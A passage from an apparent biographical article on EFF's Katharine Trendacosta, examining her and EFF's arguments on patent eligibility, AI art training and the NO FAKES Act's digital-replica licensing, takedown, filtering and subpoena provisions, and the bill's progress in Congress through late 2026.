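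Trendacosta also writes about patents. In October 2025 she opposed the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act (PERA) in a post that Techdirt reprinted as *PERA Remains A Serious Threat To Efforts Against Bad Patents* (2025). The bill would overturn *Alice v. CLS Bank*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision that an abstract idea does not become patentable just because someone carries it out on a computer. Courts have used *Alice* to strike down patents on online bingo and photo contests, and Trendacosta warned that without it, patent trolls would again go after small software companies. *PERA 2025* (Crouch, 2025) explains that the bill would replace the exceptions to patent eligibility that judges have developed with a narrower list written by Congress. Andrei Iancu, a former director of the US patent office, supported the bill at a Senate hearing on 8 October 2025 as a way to make the law clearer (*Testimony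 of Andrei Iancu*, 2025). Congress was still considering changes to the law in July 2026, when EFF (2026) joined another letter opposing the bill.

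## Generative AI and the NO FAKES Act

In June 2026, Trendacosta was campaigning against the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give people a federal property right over digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated imitations of their voice or appearance. She expected the bill to lead to censorship and companies to end up with the rights. EFF had made a similar argument about companies and artists three years earlier, in a post about AI image generators.

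### AI art and artists' bargaining power

EFF published *AI Art Generators and the Online Image Market* in spring 2023. Trendacosta probably wrote it with Cory Doctorow, a novelist who advises EFF, but this is unconfirmed, so the arguments are best treated as EFF's. A group of artists and the photo agency Getty Images had recently sued over Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its developers had trained it on a collection of five billion images from the web, mostly without the knowledge of the people who made them.

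EFF accepted that image generators could take paid work from artists, but it objected to the proposed remedy of requiring the copyright holder's permission for training. A few companies commission much of the paid work in creative fields and use standard contracts that artists cannot negotiate. An illustrator who wanted work from a large comics publisher would have to sign over the training rights along with the drawings. The publisher could then train a model on the drawings and stop hiring the illustrator, while a child making a comic at home would have no image generator to use legally. According to EFF, game companies were already making voice actors begin each recording session by waiving any control over training on their voices.

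The voice actors are good evidence that companies will demand such rights. The argument is weaker for a photographer who sells prints from her own website, because she hasn't signed away any rights and a permission rule would let her refuse or charge a fee.

EFF preferred the approach of the Writers Guild of America West, which was then negotiating with the film studios. Under the guild's proposal, AI output could not replace a writer or count as source material, and an AI script would have no credited author and give the studio no copyright. EFF thought the guild misunderstood parts of the technology but called the strategy smart, because studios guard their copyrights closely. The contract that ended the writers' strike that September barred studios from treating AI output as source material. Freelance illustrators have no comparable union contract, so EFF had less to offer them.

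In a separate post on copyright, EFF said it did not think image generators were likely to infringe. In an extract reposted by beSpacific, it warned that the theories behind the lawsuits would also interfere with research and search engines. In 2026 the EFF lawyers Tori Noble and Corynne McSherry, rather than Trendacosta, wrote about AI training and fair use.

### Two posts against the bill

The NO FAKES Act began as a discussion draft in 2023. Its sponsors introduced it in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. They introduced the current version, S. 4591 in the Senate and H.R. 8915 in the House, on 20 May 2026.

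EFF's most detailed criticism of the bill is a June 2025 post, which Techdirt reprinted as *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed*. Trendacosta appears to have written it with McSherry, EFF's legal director. The post is about the 2025 version, which added a duty to filter uploads, rules against tools for making replicas, and a way to identify anonymous users.

On 9 June 2026, nine days before a Senate Judiciary Committee vote, Trendacosta (2026) published her own, shorter post, *Tell Congress*, which asked readers to write to their representatives, much as she had during the net neutrality campaign. The committee then changed some of the wording, but its text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), keeps all the main provisions that the two posts criticize, so readers can check the posts' objections against it.

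### A right that artists can license

Trendacosta thought the real harm of a misleading replica was to privacy. The bill instead makes control over replicas a kind of property. In her post for EFF, she wrote that studios and record labels were "almost certain" to require artists to sign that control away, which she believed would give companies a new way to exploit artists.

Under the U.S. Senate text, a living person cannot sell the right outright but can license it, even exclusively. A licence from a living adult can last at most ten years. It must be in writing, carry the person's signature, and describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. A licence for someone under 18 can last at most five years, requires court approval, and ends when the person turns 18.

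Suppose a label offers an unknown singer her first record contract, on condition that she gives it an exclusive licence to make replicas of her voice. A clause allowing "any use in any medium" would probably be too vague under the bill, but one allowing the label to finish her demos and release her songs in Spanish and Japanese would probably be specific enough. The bill doesn't stop the label from insisting on the licence or require it to pay her a minimum amount. A star could refuse, but a newcomer who refused might lose the contract.

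After ten years the label could not make new recordings with the replica unless she signed again, but it could keep selling existing ones, because the bill allows licensed replicas to stay in use on the same terms after a licence expires. She might spend the rest of her career competing with Spanish albums she never sang. If a union agreement on digital replicas governed her licence, the ten-year limit and the other licence rules would not apply, and she would depend on the terms the union had negotiated.

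The NO FAKES Act would also let a record label sue other people over replicas of a singer's voice. The bill gives this power to any company that has an exclusive recording contract with an artist, even if the artist has not licensed a replica to it. The label could therefore act against a fan's video that the singer did not mind.

Trendacosta is right that artists with little bargaining power would get the least from the bill. But companies can already ask for these permissions, and EFF noted that they routinely ask entertainment workers to sign broad contracts about the future use of their likenesses. The bill would limit what those contracts could include. A privacy right alone would not solve the problem, since a label could still make the singer's consent a condition of the contract.

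In June 2026 EFF and nine other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the R Street Institute, warned the committee in a letter that an ordinary person might give up control of their face and voice by clicking through a platform's terms of service. The requirements for a signature and a specific description make this less likely. But US law often accepts a click as a signature, so a court might have to decide whether such a licence was valid.

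The NO FAKES Act's rules on what happens after death best support Trendacosta's argument about property. The right passes to heirs for ten years, and they can renew it every five years until 70 years after the death if they show recent authorised public use of the voice or likeness. Keeping a recording on sale is enough to qualify, and a law meant to protect privacy would have little reason to make protection depend on sales.

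Trendacosta overstated the scope of the right, though, when she wrote that it would cover a person's "general style". The U.S. Senate text covers only highly realistic, computer-generated imitations that are readily identifiable as a particular person's voice or appearance. It does not cover a human impressionist or a new song in a singer's style performed in a different voice.

### Parody, news and takedown notices

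Trendacosta named parody, news and criticism as lawful expression that the bill would restrict. She did not mention that the bill exempts all three. It also exempts fleeting uses, and documentaries and biographical works that do not mislead people into thinking the person really took part. None of the exemptions covers sexually explicit replicas. The 2025 post on Techdirt did acknowledge the exemptions for parody, satire and commentary, but called them "cold comfort" for people who cannot afford a lawsuit.

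Suppose a comedian posts a realistic fake video of a senator singing a love song to a campaign donor. The senator sends the platform a notice stating a good-faith belief that the video is an unauthorised replica and that no exemption applies. To be sure of avoiding liability, the platform must remove the video as soon as feasible, even though no judge has considered whether it is parody.

The 2026 version lets the comedian respond with a counter-notice, but the procedure differs from the one in the DMCA, the law behind copyright takedowns.

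| | DMCA | NO FAKES Act, committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a counter-notice | Physical or electronic | Physical, witnessed in person by a notary |
| Restoring the material | Platform must restore it after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues | Platform may restore it after at least 14 days, unless the complainant sues |
| Penalty for a knowingly false notice | Damages and legal costs | $25,000, or damages and legal costs if higher |
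| Later uploads of the same material | No duty to find them | Platforms for user uploads must remove matches |

Most of this is worse for the comedian than the DMCA. She has to find a notary, and the platform can leave the video down even if her counter-notice is perfect. The penalty for false notices is better for her, because the U.S. Senate text treats a sender who fails to consider the exemptions in good faith as having made a knowing misrepresentation. That standard is stricter than the one in copyright cases, where a sincere belief protects the sender even if it is unreasonable.

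In her post for EFF, Trendacosta dismissed the new protections against bad-faith takedowns because they "lack the teeth required to deter a malicious actor". This seems too strong a claim about a senator or a record label, who would have to take a $25,000 penalty for each notice seriously. The penalty would do less to deter someone who sends notices from abroad or under a false name. The comedian would also have to sue to collect it, and would face the same penalty for a false counter-notice.

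The rules on legal fees support the 2025 post's argument about cost. If the senator sues and wins, the comedian owes at least $5,000 plus the senator's reasonable legal fees. If the comedian wins, she recovers her own fees only if the judge decides that the senator sued in bad faith. Many people with a good parody defence would give up before reaching court.

The platform has little reason to defend her. EFF warned that a platform that misjudges whether something is satire or news faces penalties of up to $750,000 per work, though that maximum applies only to platforms that have not made a good-faith effort to comply. Others face $25,000 per work, or actual damages and profits if those are higher. The bill also limits liability to actual damages for a registered platform that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica, but this limit does not apply if the platform reasonably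 believed it was parody. Since removing the video carries no penalty, most platforms would probably remove it.

### Filters

Trendacosta wrote that the bill would in effect require filters that look for "anything that might be a digital replica", whereas current filters look for exact matches. She was wrong about current filters, because YouTube's Content ID also matches material that only resembles a reference file. The 2025 post itself criticized copyright filters for confusing different musicians playing the same piece.

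The bill also requires less filtering than she suggested. Platforms have no general duty to look for replicas, but after a platform that hosts user uploads has processed a notice, it must remove later uploads that match the replica's "digital fingerprint", a code that software calculates from a file. The U.S. Senate text requires a fingerprint so distinctive that it is effectively certain not to match different material.

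With the strictest type of fingerprint, changing a single pixel produces a different code. A filter using it would stop identical copies of the fake senator video but miss a cropped one. It would threaten less lawful speech than Content ID, but it would also give the person in the video less protection. Platforms could choose to filter more broadly, and the risk of damages might persuade some of them to.

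Even an exact match can be lawful. If a reporter posts the original clip unchanged and explains in the caption that it is fake, the fingerprint will match, but the news exemption would probably protect the post. Trendacosta found the same weakness in Content ID.

In the 2025 Techdirt post, EFF also argued that the cost of these systems would make it harder for new services to compete with the largest technology companies, and suggested that this might be why some of those companies accepted the bill. Small platforms are not exempt from the filtering duty, though how quickly each must act depends on what is feasible for it. A basic fingerprint check is much cheaper to build than Content ID, but handling notices and legal disputes may cost a small platform more than the software.

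### Tools and anonymous users

The 2025 version extended liability beyond replicas to the tools that produce them. EFF warned in the Techdirt reprint that developers would hesitate to invest in a product that an unproven allegation could force offline.

The U.S. Senate text limits this to tools for imitating "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without permission. It applies if that is the tool's main purpose, the tool has little other commercial use, or the company markets it that way. It would cover an app sold as a way to make one famous singer perform any lyrics, but not a general image generator, even if some customers used it to imitate real people.

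EFF's concern about allegations is better founded. An app store that receives a notice about a tool has to remove the tool to be sure of avoiding liability. The developer's remedies are also unclear, because the statements the bill requires in a counter-notice are all about replicas rather than tools. Similarly, the penalty for false notices covers false claims that something is an unauthorised replica, but does not clearly cover false claims that an app is a prohibited tool.

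EFF's objection about anonymity is mostly right. EFF wrote in the 2025 post that a court clerk, rather than a judge, could order a service to identify a user without any proof. Under the committee's text, the person in the video or another eligible claimant, such as a singer's label, gives the clerk a copy of the takedown notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn statement that they will use the information only to protect their rights under the bill. If the paperwork is in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena. The claimant does not have to show that the video is unlawful, although EFF exaggerated slightly in writing that "anyone" could get a subpoena.

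If the comedian posts anonymously, the senator could use a subpoena to learn her name before any court has considered whether the video is parody. The bill does not require the platform to warn her first. She would also have to give her name and address to file a counter-notice. EFF said people had already used similar subpoenas in copyright cases to silence critics.

### The supporters' case

Copyright does not protect a voice. If someone uses AI to make a new song that sounds like Drake without copying any of his recordings or lyrics, Drake may have no copyright claim. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) gave a fake Drake and The Weeknd song as an example of what the NO FAKES Act would address. Some states protect voices and likenesses, but their laws differ. A federal right would cover people in every state.

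The sponsors also had a practical reason to create a property right. Section 230, the law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post, does not apply to intellectual property. The U.S. Senate text classifies the new right as intellectual property, so a person could sue a platform that ignored a notice. Under an ordinary privacy law, the platform could rely on Section 230 unless Congress wrote an exception. Neither post explains how a privacy right would deal with this problem.

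The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported earlier versions of the bill. Its 2023 contract with the studios, which ended a four-month strike, already included rules on consent and pay for digital replicas. The bill's exemption for union agreements would leave such rules in place. This exemption may be better for actors in a strong union than a fixed ten-year limit, but it would not help people who work without a union.

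Record labels stand to gain directly because the bill would let them sue over replicas of their artists. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, said the bill offered protection "while securing freedom of expression", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026). Broadcasters also support it. Curtis LeGeyt, president of their trade association, spoke of the trust that local stations work to earn, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Judiciary Committee OKs ‘NO FAKES Act’* (2026). A convincing fake of a local newsreader could damage that trust.

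The Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), which campaigns for stronger intellectual property rights, also welcomed the committee's vote. It supports the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, a bill that Trendacosta opposed in 2025. According to S&P Global (2026), the coalition behind the NO FAKES Act also included major technology firms.

EFF agreed that replicas could do real harm, for example by making it seem that someone had endorsed a product. EFF's *NO FAKES Act One Pager (June 2025)* (2025) argued that existing law already dealt with many such cases and that Congress could fill any gaps with narrower measures. The 2025 post also urged Congress to wait and see how the TAKE IT DOWN Act worked. That law, passed earlier the same year, targets the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. EFF considered it deeply flawed because it pressured platforms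 to monitor online speech, including encrypted messages.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rules for platforms took effect on 19 May 2026, a day before the sponsors reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, so Congress had almost no experience with those rules. By waiting, Congress would learn how often people misuse the TAKE IT DOWN Act's takedown process, but much less about cloned singers or fake endorsements, which that act does not cover.

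### The bill in Congress

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026 (Donaldson, 2026). According to Cogent Strategies, however, the Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised concerns about free speech, and the Democrat Alex Padilla raised concerns about the obligations on platforms.

The committee's changes addressed few of Trendacosta's objections and left the takedown system and the subpoenas in place. One change requires living adults to sign their own licences, whereas the introduced version let a representative sign for them. Another protects people who make a replica that resembles someone by pure coincidence, if the person it resembles is not publicly known or their likeness has no commercial value. A third exempts material that players create inside video games from the rules on user uploads.

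On 30 September the bill's lead Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He had voted for the bill in committee, but now said it was not ready. Like Trendacosta, he was concerned about satire, and he asked whether the bill could affect *The Onion* or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that it did not threaten free speech and would help stop online scams. Chris Coons, the lead Democratic sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

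Cruz offered to keep working with Blackburn, but the bill appears not to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. The Senate could still hold an ordinary vote, but unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
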